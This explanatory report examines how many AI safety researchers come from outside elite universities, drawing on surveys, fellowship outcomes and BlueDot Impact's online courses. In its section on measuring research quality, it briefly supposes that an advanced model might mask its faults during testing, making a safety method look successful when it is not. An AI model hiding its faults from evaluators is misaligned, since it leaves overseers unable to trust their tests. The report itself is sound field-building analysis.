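# AI safety researchers from outside elite universities

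## What counts as elite, as an open route and as success

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by malfunctioning, being misused or pursuing aims their developers never intended. Many AI safety researchers studied at a few famous universities, and the field does much of its student recruitment there. Others took free online courses, joined remote research projects, taught themselves or switched from another career, and some studied in countries where English is not the main language. Funders and programme directors want to know how many good researchers arrive in these other ways, because it helps them decide where to look for more. The answer depends heavily on what "elite", "route" and "good" mean.

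### The work and the usual way in

Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe the technical side of the field as work on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. They divide it into four areas. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm would be, for example by testing how much a model helps someone attack a computer network. Development covers what engineers do before release, such as filtering weapons knowledge out of the training data. Control means monitoring a running system and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience, which they made a separate area only in 2026, means preparing institutions for failures that happen anyway. They don't cover policy research, although some of the field's training programmes also take policy researchers.

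More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to that document, and their affiliations give a fair picture of who employs safety researchers. They work at AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba), government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and its Korean and Japanese counterparts, university departments, and nonprofits like the Center for AI Safety. According to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the jobs cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Empirical researchers run experiments on current models, which takes a lot of programming, while theoretical work is closer to mathematics. The vast majority of research leads have a PhD. People who run experiments under a lead do not always need one, and strong software engineers can sometimes move directly into these roles.

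A newcomer usually first encounters AI safety perhaps through a book, a podcast or a friend in a student group, and then takes a course, often a few weeks of readings and discussion. Next comes a research project, done alone or in a research camp, which is a part-time, usually remote programme where a team works on a safety project for some weeks or months. After that comes a fellowship, a selective and usually paid, full-time programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and then, with luck, a job. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has a grid that places programmes by how ready an applicant should be. The top stage includes MATS, which describes itself as the largest AI safety research fellowship, and the fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI. The placements were made with an AI model's help, and the post calls them "somewhat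 vibes based", so the grid is a rough guide at best.

Fellowships matter because they give newcomers a few months to earn a strong reference. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that employers learn more from a trusted colleague's strong reference than from credentials, interviews or even publications. But Pivotal Research, which runs its own fellowship, puts acceptance rates at such programmes between 1% and 5%.

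Careers follow this order only loosely, since people skip steps and some repeat them. One fellow listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* already had a PhD in alignment from King's College London and two earlier fellowships, including MATS, and was teaching on introductory courses at the same time.

### Which universities are elite

From here on, an elite university is one of the 15 with the best average position in two world rankings, QS for 2019 and Times Higher Education (THE) for 2020, unless a source uses another list. The list comes from Rose (2021), *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, which used it to count how many respondents had attended a top university. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, surveyed about 200 people by invitation between September and November 2020. Most respondents worked on, or were interested in, problems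 that bear on the long-run future, including AI.

Rose concedes that any such list is arguable. This one leaves out the University of California, Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy describes as the only debatable inclusion that would meaningfully change the results. Adding it would raise the share of respondents with an elite education from 61% to 66%. The share depends much more on which degrees are counted. The 61% includes anyone who had studied at a listed university at any level, and counting only undergraduate study lowers it to 44%.

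The list leaves out some highly selective institutions, which hardly affects that survey but matters a good deal for the wider question. The two rankings do not cover institutions that teach only undergraduates, so American liberal arts colleges such as Swarthmore or Williams cannot appear on the list, however hard they are to get into. Highly selective national schools can appear in the rankings but fall well short of the top 15. The École Polytechnique near Paris admits several hundred students a year, most of the French ones through a competitive examination after two or more years of preparation. The Indian Institutes of Technology choose their undergraduates by an examination that more than a million people enter. World rankings give heavy weight to research output and academic reputation, neither of which measures the ability of incoming students.

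The group "outside the elite" is very mixed. It includes a Berkeley graduate, a graduate of the École Polytechnique, someone who came near the top of the Indian entrance examination, and someone from a local college that no ranking covers. If researchers from outside the top 15 do well, that could mean either that selectivity matters little or that rankings measure it poorly. Telling these apart requires knowing which non-elite universities the researchers attended, which a single percentage for elite graduates doesn't show.

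A separate label, "non-Anglophone", applies to universities in countries where English is not the main language of public life, whatever language they teach in. ETH Zurich is therefore non-Anglophone, even though it teaches many of its master's courses in English. It is also elite, because it was in the top 15 of both rankings. The National University of Singapore counts as Anglophone. India is harder to classify because its higher courts and Institutes of Technology use English. But most Indians conduct public life in Hindi or a regional language, so Indian universities count as non-Anglophone.

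### Study, route and workplace

An open route is a way into the field that doesn't require a place at a particular university, whether through an online course, a remote camp, self-study or a career switch. People often confuse where researchers studied, how they entered the field and where they work now, but any combination is possible. A graduate of an unranked university can win a place at MATS, and an Oxford graduate can take a free online course. Even if many participants in an online course now work in AI safety, that alone is not evidence that the field is drawing on people from outside elite universities, because the participants may already have been elite graduates.

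Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, runs one of the most competitive programmes in the field and has a PhD in physics from the University of Queensland, which is not an elite university on Rose's list. At Queensland, Kidd also helped to organise the campus group for effective altruism, the movement for doing the most good with limited resources. The movement has supplied many AI safety researchers, and its campus groups are not limited to elite universities.

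Some alumni of Pivotal Research have gone on to start PhDs at Oxford and Stanford. Anyone who later asks where they have studied will record an elite university, even for those who had no connection to one when they entered the field. Rose suspects that Oxford was popular for graduate study among the survey's respondents partly because it then housed two research institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute. Some of those people may have chosen the university because the work was there. Identifying whom recruiters miss requires knowing where people were studying, or had studied, at first contact, which hardly any dataset records.

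### What counts as a good researcher

Most AI research can easily be judged by whether a system does better on some task. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contrasts this with safety research, which is preventive and succeeds when certain harmful outcomes never occur. Nobody can count the disasters that a given researcher averted. An advanced model might also mask its faults during testing, which could make a safety method look successful when it isn't. People therefore rely on proxies. In this report, a productive researcher is someone with a full-time safety research role or a record of safety publications. These are different tests, so which one applies has to be clear each time.

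The most common proxy for success is a job. MATS announced in mid-2026 that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Such figures can include different kinds of work. In a 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents said they were working on alignment, the part of safety research concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. That included 49% who had jobs or internships in alignment and 29% who were doing independent research. Counting only jobs with an employer would exclude the independent researchers and the interns. The 72 respondents were also only 46% of the alumni, and those doing well were probably keener to reply.

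The job test has a deeper weakness, because getting a job depends on vacancies as well as ability. People MATS interviewed in 2025 said that organisations with money to hire still turned promising candidates away because too few senior researchers could supervise juniors. This shortage probably affects outsiders more, because employers rely heavily on references from people they already trust, and someone who studied far from the Bay Area or London has had fewer chances to work with such people.

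Publications avoid that problem, since anyone can write a paper, but the word covers very different kinds of work. MATS found that 68% of the surveyed alumni had published alignment work during or since the programme. The most common kind, at 45%, was a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Some forum posts have shaped the field more than many conference papers have, but posting on a forum is hardly the same achievement as publishing at a conference.

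Counts of safety researchers also depend on where the papers come from. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides (2026)* draws part of its collection of safety papers from a list of 35 labs and some individual authors whom its researchers found through earlier work. Such a search will find nearly everyone at Anthropic or Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, but it could easily miss a lone researcher in Brazil or an academic who does relevant work without calling it "safety". 80,000 Hours says a lot of useful university research isn't labelled as safety. A count based on such a search will tend to understate the number of researchers from outside elite universities.

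Citation counts are an imperfect measure of quality because they depend partly on a paper's age. In its call for summer 2026 fellows, MATS credited its fellows with more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. A few months later, its announcement gave figures of more than 200 papers and 12,300 citations, an increase of about a third in papers and two thirds in citations. Older papers keep collecting citations even if their authors do no further work, so comparing citation totals would favour elite graduates if they entered the field earlier, regardless of the quality of their work.

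Finally, some programmes count the organisations their alumni have founded. MATS says about 10% of its alumni are founders, but its description of what they founded varies. In its call for fellows, MATS writes of co-founding AI safety startups, whereas Kidd, in an appeal for funding, includes "orgs or teams". Starting a team inside an existing company is much easier than founding a startup. Counting founders does capture a benefit that the other measures miss, which is the jobs founders create for other researchers. MATS alumni helped start Apollo Research, for example, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

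### Shares and rates

In a hypothetical country, 1,000 elite graduates and 20,000 other graduates finish university in a year, and 20 of the elite graduates and 40 of the others become AI safety researchers. Elite graduates then have a one-third share of the 60 new researchers, but they become researchers at a rate of 2%, ten times the 0.2% rate for other graduates.

The share and the rates can each mislead on their own. Someone who knows only the share might underestimate the importance of elite universities, where a recruiter who talks to graduates at random would meet a future researcher ten times as often as elsewhere. But recruiting only on elite campuses, as the rates alone might seem to justify, would miss the 40 researchers from other universities who make up most of the intake.

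If *s* is the elite share of researchers, the two are linked by a simple formula:

ratio of rates = *s* / (1 − *s*) × (number of other graduates / number of elite graduates)

In the example, the gap in rates is 0.5 × 20 = 10. A survey of researchers can supply *s* but not the second factor, which depends on who counts as a possible researcher. Suppose that only people with quantitative degrees could do the work, that there are 500 of them among the elite graduates and 4,000 among the rest, and that all 60 researchers come from these two groups. The rates become 4% and 1%, and the gap shrinks from tenfold to fourfold, although the number of researchers from each group is unchanged. A gap in rates also does not show that elite graduates are better suited to the work. They may just have been more likely to hear about it, if recruiters went to elite universities.

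Rose reports that 7% of the 2020 respondents had been undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 8% at Oxford and 8% at Cambridge. MIT had only about 4,500 undergraduates, compared with about 12,000 each at Oxford and Cambridge, so an MIT undergraduate was roughly twice as likely to end up in the survey. The survey was invitation-only, so that likelihood depends partly on whom Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers happened to know.

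## Where AI safety researchers studied

Nobody appears to have published a census of AI safety researchers by university. As of December 2026, the most detailed figures are still those Rose reported from Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, which covered people known to one funder, many of whom did not work on AI. There are also a few counts of staff at particular organisations. Several surveys of researchers have come out since 2020, but their published results do not include respondents' universities.

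### The invited group of 2020

Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, offering each $200 as a payment or a donation, and 217 replied. That is a very high response rate for a questionnaire that probably took about three hours, so non-response is a small problem compared with how people were chosen. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community-building and other fields to recommend people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good. As a guide, an adviser should have been willing to give up a one-time donation of $150,000 to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being shut out of the field. Staff then adjusted the list using their own judgement and a few more opinions.

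Rose reports that 61% of the 217 respondents had studied at an elite university, and 44% had done so as undergraduates. This means about 95 started at an elite university, about 37 started elsewhere and attended one for graduate study, and about 85 never studied at one. So roughly three in ten of those who started elsewhere had gone on to an elite university by 2020.

About half of the respondents who attended elite universities as undergraduates went to MIT, Oxford or Cambridge. Relative to university size, about as many went to Yale as to MIT, and about as many went to Harvard and Stanford as to Oxford and Cambridge. Harvard, Stanford and Yale each have roughly 6,000 to 7,000 undergraduates, so at those rates they probably account for most of the other half. That would leave very few respondents from the other nine universities on the list combined.

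Rose gives the education figures only for the whole group, which included people working on biosecurity, government policy and the growth of the effective altruism movement, along with many whose plans were still unclear. So the share among technical AI safety researchers could be higher or lower.

The field has also grown since then, from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, of which about 600 were in technical research, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025). At least 700 of the 2025 positions are therefore newer than the survey. If 44% of the 2022 workforce had been undergraduates at elite universities and everyone stayed, the share in 2025 could be anything from 16% to 80%, depending on who took the new jobs.

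### Why the invited group looks so different from the wider movement

For comparison, the EA Survey is open to anyone who identifies with effective altruism. Dullaghan (2019), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, analysed 2,513 valid responses. Of the 1,556 respondents who named their undergraduate university, 310 (20%) had attended one of the world's top 20. Rose, using his own list of 15 universities, puts the figure at about 15%, a third of the share in the invited group.

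| | Invited group, 2020 | Open survey, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 217 | 2,513 |
| Undergraduates at an elite university | 44% | about 15% |
| Undergraduates at Oxford or Cambridge | about 16% | 7.7% |
| Doctorate, finished or in progress | 39% | 16% |
| Studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 68% | 60–70% |

Missing answers cannot explain the gap. Nearly 40% of the EA Survey's respondents did not name an undergraduate university, but more than 90% of them would have to be graduates of elite universities to bring such graduates' share of the survey up to 44%. Choice of subject does not explain the gap either, since the two groups had studied science and engineering in similar proportions.

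If the EA Survey roughly represents the pool from which the advisers drew names, the formula for the ratio of rates shows how strongly the invitation list favoured elite graduates:

0.44 / 0.56 × 0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 4.5

People in the effective altruism movement who had been undergraduates at elite universities were about four and a half times as likely to be on the list as those who had not. This figure is rough because the EA Survey overrepresents people who subscribe to the movement's newsletters and websites, and, as Dullaghan points out, nobody knows the makeup of the whole movement.

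The advisers may have picked unusually able people, who are more common at elite universities, or people they already knew, more of whom came from elite universities. Both explanations are plausible, and which is right matters a lot to anyone deciding where to recruit. If ability explains the gap, a search among strangers at other universities would find few people who meet the same standard, but if acquaintance explains it, the search could find many.

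Personal acquaintance certainly played some part. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that its method excluded promising people whom neither it nor its advisers knew well, and it expected to have missed many people doing valuable work. It also looked for people close enough to the movement that they would not find a long and personal questionnaire odd.

Timing narrowed the list further. On average, respondents said they first heard about effective altruism or related ideas in 2015, and people seem to have taken two to four years to become involved enough for advisers to recommend them. Someone who discovered the field in 2018 would probably have been missing from a list drawn up in 2020, however good they were. The survey therefore favours routes that were already working in the mid-2010s.

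Rose found that respondents were spread unevenly among the top 15 universities, which suggests that acquaintance produced the gap. All 15 are highly selective, so if ability were the main cause, respondents would probably be spread more evenly among them. A few campuses with active student groups, or with friends of the advisers, would produce the uneven pattern. This evidence doesn't prove that acquaintance was the cause, because an adviser's acquaintances need not be mostly elite graduates.

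The most useful evidence on ability comes from a second round of judgements. Advisers gave each respondent a weight, which was their best guess at how much good the person's career would do. Someone with a weight of 200 counted for as much as two people with a weight of 100. If *s* is the elite share of respondents by headcount, and *E* and *O* are the average weights of elite graduates and of everyone else, then

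elite share by weight = *sE* / (*sE* + (1 − *s*)*O*)

Rose found that the undergraduate share was 44% both by headcount and by weight, so *E* and *O* must have been about equal. The weights could show a difference between groups. People who had studied science or engineering made up 68% of respondents by headcount but 75% by weight, so their average weight must have been about 1.4 times that of the others.

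Among people on the list, then, the advisers did not expect more from elite graduates than from anyone else. This is still compatible with the ability explanation, because everyone on the list had already met a high standard. Elite graduates could meet it far more often than other people and still look no better among those who did. Similarly, tall people are much more likely to become professional basketball players, but the tallest players are not usually the best. The equal weights do count against the idea that advisers held elite graduates to a lower standard. If they had, the weaker elite graduates who got in should have pulled the elite average down.

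Even so, I would not lean on the weights very hard.

One adviser weighted all 217 people using short career summaries and colleagues' comments, usually relying on general impressions, and the other advisers changed the weights where they disagreed. People who had worked in the field for longer tended to get higher weights. A few respondents received far larger weights than the rest, so a handful of careers could noticeably raise or lower the weighted share.

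Both explanations are probably partly right, but the 44% figure better describes whom a funder knew in 2020 than where good researchers come from.

In the 2024 EA Survey, nearly 30% of the 1,652 people who named a university had attended one in the world's top 25. That figure includes graduate study and uses a longer list of top universities than the 2019 figure, so it does not show that the movement has become more elite.

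### Counts of staff

Sometime after the 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities, a think tank whose researchers also work on the EA Survey, counted how many of its own research and executive staff had attended a top-25 university for any part of their education or postdoctoral work. The total was 13 of 41, or 32%. That is only about half of Rose's 61%, even though Rose used a shorter list of universities and didn't count postdoctoral posts. One possible reason is that Rethink Priorities hired through open applications and test tasks, whereas Open Philanthropy's list depended on recommendations. But the jobs also differed, and only about a dozen of the staff worked on long-term risks, so most of them were not AI safety researchers.

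An older tally covers AI safety organisations, but it records doctorates rather than universities. Based on staff pages and LinkedIn profiles, 7 of 21 researchers had at least started a PhD: 1 of 8 at Redwood Research, 5 of 11 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 1 of 2 at the Alignment Research Center. The organisations were tiny at the time, and the Redwood figure leaves out recent hires.

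Anthropic gives more current figures for a much larger staff on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. It says that about half of its technical staff have PhDs, about half had no earlier experience in machine learning, and plenty of colleagues never went to college. These figures cover all technical staff, most of whom may not work on safety, and Anthropic has an interest in appearing open to applicants from any background.

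If staff at two organisations had the same undergraduate backgrounds, the organisation with more PhDs would probably have a higher share of staff who had studied at an elite university at some point. Undergraduate figures are therefore better for comparing groups.

The only recent figures on where employees of leading AI companies studied come from Resume Genius, which sells CV-writing software. In November 2025, its *Best jobs for big tech and AI companies* used LinkedIn to count people who had ever worked at OpenAI or Anthropic. It found 589 from Stanford, 520 from Berkeley, 300 from MIT, 255 from Carnegie Mellon and 231 from Harvard. These five universities accounted for more than half of the people it found.

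Resume Genius looked only at 50 highly rated American colleges, so its total excludes graduates of Oxford, Toronto, Tsinghua and ordinary state universities. Readers therefore can't use it to work out what share of the two companies' staff went to an elite university. The count also includes salespeople, lawyers and people who stayed for only a month.

The numbers are more useful for showing how much the definition of "elite" matters. Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon are outside Rose's top 15, but they supplied 775 of the 1,895 people from the five leading universities, or 41%. A recruiter who considered only the top 15 would have skipped two of the four universities that sent the most people to these companies.

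Location probably explains some of this. Stanford and Berkeley are close to the two companies' offices, and in the same analysis, the University of Washington sent a larger share of its alumni to nearby Microsoft than any other college did. Students near an employer can take internships during term and meet its staff at events. If AI safety organisations hire the same way, a university's distance from the Bay Area or London may matter as much as its rank.

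### What later surveys recorded

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post the funder published under its new name, reports what influenced the careers of 329 respondents, but not where they studied. A quarter of them put a university group among their top four influences.

The post also includes the career stories of eight people whom its author considers to be doing valuable work. Two of them came across AI safety as students at Harvard, one through the student group at Oxford, and Kidd while doing a PhD at Queensland. The other four stories do not say where the person studied. The story of Apollo Research's founder, for example, lists degrees in cognitive science and computer science and graduate work in machine learning, but does not name a university. Even with this information, eight people picked by a funder would be weak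 evidence of where AI safety researchers generally studied.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) came closer to the right population in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, which covered about 125 alignment researchers, most of them under 30. The three work at AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research. They found nearly all of their respondents by posting on LessWrong, and the sample included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and AI Safety Camp. About 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation.

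The published results cover age, gender, politics, personality, role and employer, but not which universities respondents attended. A question about undergraduate study would have been a useful check on the 2020 figures, because an open call on a forum can reach people whom a funder's advisers have never met. The sample would still have had its own bias, towards people who read LessWrong and had time to respond.

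Surveys of experts have collected other background details. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rank research priorities in AI reliability and security, reports that about half of its participants held academic positions and over a quarter did research in industry. The most common level of experience was five to ten years. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics about their degrees, the country where they work and their years of experience. Country of work is a poor guide to where researchers studied because the field's jobs cluster in two places. For example, someone who studied in Warsaw or Nairobi and now works in London would be listed under the United Kingdom.

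*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compares machine-learning researchers in general by the continent where they were undergraduates, using a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies expert opinion on AI. Those who had studied in North America thought it more likely that advanced AI would turn out very badly than those who had studied in Europe or Asia, and they tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. Many of the highest-ranked universities are American, so the share of AI safety researchers from elite universities could partly reflect regional differences in how worried people are, rather than differences in ability. The analysis doesn't separate elite American universities from the others, so it can't show how large this effect is.

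### Why papers do not fill the gap

Nearly all research papers list their authors' institutions. *What holds AI safety together*, by a team of social science PhD students, maps co-authorship across 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more papers than any university, but elite universities scored highest on eigenvector centrality, a measure that is high for institutions whose collaborators are well connected. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which counts a much broader set of articles, also places Carnegie Mellon and Stanford near the top, behind Google.

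The institution listed on a paper is where the author worked or studied at the time. A Stanford professor may have earned their first degree anywhere, and an MIT graduate employed by Anthropic is counted only under Anthropic.

The choice of papers in *What holds AI safety together* may also have favoured elite universities. The PhD students picked them by hand, starting from landmark papers, and checked the list against four reading lists, including a Harvard course syllabus and the recommendations of a Berkeley research centre. In the comments, one reader estimated that adding the papers listed by fellowships and research camps would bring the total to 400 or 500. The team agreed that a larger collection would be an important check. They also accepted that fellows might list their graduate programme as their affiliation, which would credit a university with work done at a fellowship.

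A proper count would have to start with individual researchers and trace each one back to a first degree. This would be manageable, because *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* already lists 70 organisations that do technical safety work, and their staff pages would supply most of the names. About 600 people work in technical research, so a random sample of 200 would give the share with first degrees from elite universities to within about six percentage points.

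The main difficulty would be people whose first degree is not public. Suppose this were true of 50 of the 200, and 60 of the other 150 had been undergraduates at an elite university. The elite share of the sample could then be anywhere from 30% to 55%, a range too wide to be much use. Whoever ran the count would have to write to those 50 and ask, and would also need another way to find independent researchers, who don't appear on any organisation's staff page and may well have different backgrounds from those who do.

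## Open online courses

An online course is the easiest open route to enter because it requires no campus, supervisor or move to another city. The best-known provider is BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that offers free courses in AI safety and pandemic prevention. It began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, according to its *About us* page, and has since raised $71 million.

Jamie Bernardi, who ran a reading group in Cambridge and later helped run the course, recalls that newcomers kept leaving because they couldn't follow the discussion. In 2020 the usual advice to beginners was to read everything on a specialist forum or ask researchers to talk, and Bernardi thinks having to ask deterred people who were afraid of looking foolish. Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, drew up a curriculum for the local group. When the pandemic came, the organisers took applications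 online, and people applied from around the world.

### How a course works

Most people start with a course on where advanced AI is heading, how it could cause harm and what might prevent that. The course, BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. For each of the five units, participants spend three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others on Zoom for a two-hour discussion led by a facilitator. In the last unit, they choose a problem to focus on and make a plan.

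The discussions also give people a reason to finish the reading. Bernardi puts the average completion rate of BlueDot's courses at about 75%, whereas large open courses such as Coursera's often reach only 20%. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer local organizer sign ups open* reports a 63% completion rate for a similar course that local groups run for their own members.

People who want to do technical work can go on to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a 30-hour course with the same format. Its topics include interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and ways of controlling models that nobody fully trusts. Participants need to know roughly how language models learn, which a two-hour introductory course covers. After *Technical AI Safety*, they can apply for a Project Sprint, which BlueDot Impact describes as another 30 hours of safety research or engineering with weekly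 advice from a mentor. Applicants must be able to code.

Projects used to be part of the main course. Adam Jones, who worked on the course at BlueDot, reports in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024) that half of that course's participants submitted a project and 28% produced a high-quality one. To count as high quality, a project had to be new, well explained and useful to other people.

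Both courses and the sprint are free and would take a participant about 85 hours in total. BlueDot considered charging. *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that several potentially very strong participants said in interviews that a fee would stop them from taking part. Students and civil servants were especially likely to say so.

BlueDot also helps people after the course. Its staff introduce promising participants to hiring managers and people who run fellowships. It offers Rapid Grants of up to $20,000 for projects and Career Transition Grants of $20,000 to $200,000 for people leaving a job to enter the field. Landes (2026) counted 77 rapid grants worth just over $50,000 in total, an average of about $650. Applicants for the larger grants don't need a conventional background in safety, according to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*,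 but they do need to show evidence that they can carry out their plan.

For someone who studied far from the field's main centres, the introductions a course provides may be more useful than its teaching. Anyone can read the course materials for free, but reading them alone doesn't put a student in contact with people who could write them a reference.

### Who gets in

Places in the discussion groups are limited. In 2022 BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 applicants, or 76%. By March 2025 the acceptance rate was 28% for the alignment course, 47% for the governance course and 60–70% for a five-day introduction, according to *Why not just send people to BlueDot*, a post by an organiser of local groups. BlueDot now rejects more than half of applicants to its AGI Strategy course.

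BlueDot Impact gives more weight to what applicants are doing than to their credentials. Its *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* says that staff have turned down plenty of people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications, and accepted people with more modest titles who were already taking action. Staff want to see applicants going to events, building things, writing or applying for jobs. This should help capable people from little-known universities, although it also favours those who already know what the field considers a good plan.

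More than a thousand people applied to the March 2024 alignment course. An AI model scored the applications against set criteria, and a staff member then made each decision, based mostly on the answers to three open questions.

Around the same time, BlueDot stopped asking applicants which university they had attended. Jones explains that staff removed the menu of universities, which was slow to load, because university "wasn't a great predictor of applicant success". Hardly anyone else who selects people for AI safety programmes has said publicly whether university predicts anything. But Jones gives no figures and doesn't define success, which could mean getting a place or doing well on the course.

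BlueDot's own ratings of applicants did not predict results much better. In Jones (2024), *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, 14% of the participants whose applications had earned the top rating produced a high-quality project, compared with 12% of the rest. Facilitators did single out more of the top-rated group as especially promising (11% against 5%). All of these people had already been admitted, which makes differences between them harder to see. Still, if a careful reading of the whole application does so little to predict who will do a good project, it's not very surprising that the name of a university doesn't predict it well either.

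Jones also looked up a few of the rejected applicants and concluded that BlueDot Impact should probably have accepted them, since they had either entered the field or were seriously trying to. Some rejected applicants find a place on a course elsewhere. BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups were running courses from its materials by early 2024.

About 60% of the people BlueDot accepted onto the course in March 2024 came through a recommendation. The effective altruism community accounted for 20%, and 80,000 Hours for another 15%. BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who had heard of the course through the LessWrong forum but only 14% of those who came from its LinkedIn advertisements, and none of the latter became what Jones calls a strong participant. He blames the advertising, which he thought was poor, and early results from the next round suggested that BlueDot had since improved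 it a great deal.

The course drew heavily on people with some connection to the field, so it reached fewer complete outsiders than its open application form might suggest. Those people weren't necessarily elite graduates, who were a small minority in the open survey of the effective altruism movement.

### What became of the 2022 participants

In May 2024 BlueDot Impact published a study of the 342 people it had offered places on its 2022 alignment course. Staff judged from the applications that 18 were already working on AI safety. In January 2024 they sent the alumni a survey, and also looked for each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts. They concluded that 123 were by then working roughly full-time on AI safety.

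| | People | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the field when accepted | 18 | 5% |
| Entered later, having already wanted to | 85 | 25% |
| Entered later, with no such interest on applying | 20 | 6% |
| In the field by early 2024 | 123 | 36% |

BlueDot rounds the last figure to 37%. This is a high conversion rate (here, the share of a programme's participants who later work or publish in AI safety). Excluding the 18 who were already in the field, about a third of participants had entered it within two years.

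The 36% is a share of everyone offered a place, though, and BlueDot did not reliably record attendance in 2022. Some of the 123 may have dropped out after a week or never attended, in which case the course had little to do with their careers. But if all 123 finished, the rate among people who completed the course would be higher than 36%.

It's also unclear how many of them are researchers. BlueDot looked for work motivated by AI safety, which could include policy, operations or running student groups. By the count quoted earlier, 123 people would have been nearly a third of the field in 2022 and about a ninth of it in 2025. It's more likely that BlueDot used a broader definition of AI safety work than that count did, although one round of one course could conceivably have supplied that many people, as there were few other structured ways into the field at the time.

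The 20 in the table matter most to a funder, because BlueDot considers them counterfactual, meaning that they would not have entered the field without the course. In their applications, these 20 had either planned a different career or given no career plans. Staff compared the applications with what each person had done since, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of the 20 would not be working in AI safety without the course, although the study's conclusion counts all 20 as counterfactual.

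Twenty out of 342 is a counterfactual rate of about 6%. If "most" meant only 11 people, the rate would be about 3%. ChatGPT also came out during those two years, in November 2022, and many people who had never planned to work on AI risk began to think about it. Some of the 20 might have done so even if they had never heard of BlueDot.

The 6% could also be too low. It is based on the assumption that all 85 people who already wanted to work in AI safety would have done so without the course, but people often fail to carry out tentative career plans. If the course was decisive for only 17 of the 85 and all of the 20, the rate would be 11%.

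The course was cheap. At roughly £440 per student, it would have cost about £150,000 for 342 people, or £7,500 for each of the 20. If only half of the 20 joined the field because of the course, it would have cost £15,000 for each additional person.

### Would they have come anyway?

Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course, doubts that anyone can work out its effect. He argued in 2024 that people take a course because the subject already interests them, so "you'll never know the counterfactual". Most participants had read a book or some blog posts about AI safety before they applied.

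In the 2022 figures, 85 of the 105 people (81%) who entered AI safety after being accepted by BlueDot had wanted to work in it beforehand. BlueDot could estimate its course's effect by comparing people who only just got in with people who only just missed out, since the two groups should have been about equally interested. It hasn't published such a comparison, and neither had any of the other programmes in an audit of 17.

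BlueDot replies that a course is useful even to people who were already on their way, because it helps them find a good job sooner and do it better. The size of this benefit depends on how much sooner they start. If each of the 20 counterfactual people works in the field for five years, the course adds 100 years of work. If the other 85 each start six months earlier, that adds about 42 more years, but if they start only a month earlier, it adds about seven. BlueDot reports that people described such a speed-up in their survey answers, but it does not say how long it was.

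A shortage of jobs weakens the reply. If a participant gets a job six months early and another good candidate misses out on it, the field gains much less than six months of work. BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1* accepts that more people want to work on AI safety than existing organisations can take on, which is partly why BlueDot has begun helping participants start new ones.

### The claims of 2026

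BlueDot Impact now makes much larger claims and explains them much less. As of late 2026, it advertises more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course.

BlueDot does not say what counts as an impactful role. A research job at Anthropic presumably would, but an internship, a fellowship, a period of grant-funded study or a job in biosecurity might too. BlueDot also does not say which courses and years the 25% covers, how it found out what people were doing, or whether "graduates" includes those who stopped attending. The 25% might also include people who already had a suitable job and changed employers.

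The 25% figure may describe a recent or especially successful group of alumni, or a much wider range of jobs than full-time AI safety work. It can't mean that a quarter of all alumni do such work full-time, because that would be at least 2,500 people. The whole field has two to three thousand, according to an October 2026 interview that BlueDot Impact published with its chief executive, Dewi Erwan. On the page for its technical course, BlueDot says only that "100s" of the people it has trained now work on making AI go well, which would be less than 10% of 10,000 alumni.

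It is unclear how many people BlueDot has trained. The organization gives the total as 10,000 in some places and 12,000 in another. In its published history, it reports 400 participants in 2022 and 900 people trained in 2023, yet in early 2024 it reported over 2,000 graduates.

The 25% is not comparable with the 36% from the 2022 study, because one covers six months and the other two years, and they may not count the same jobs. BlueDot has also become much more selective. A course that accepts a quarter or half of its applicants should have a higher conversion rate than one that accepts three quarters, even if the teaching is no better.

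### Where participants come from

BlueDot has published a little data on participants' countries. Jones classed people on the March 2024 course as strong participants if they had a top-rated application, a high-quality project or a facilitator's recommendation. Among strong participants whose country he knew, 94% came from countries with a GDP per person above $20,000, compared with 81% of the others. The odds of counting as strong were therefore roughly three to four times as high for people from these richer countries.

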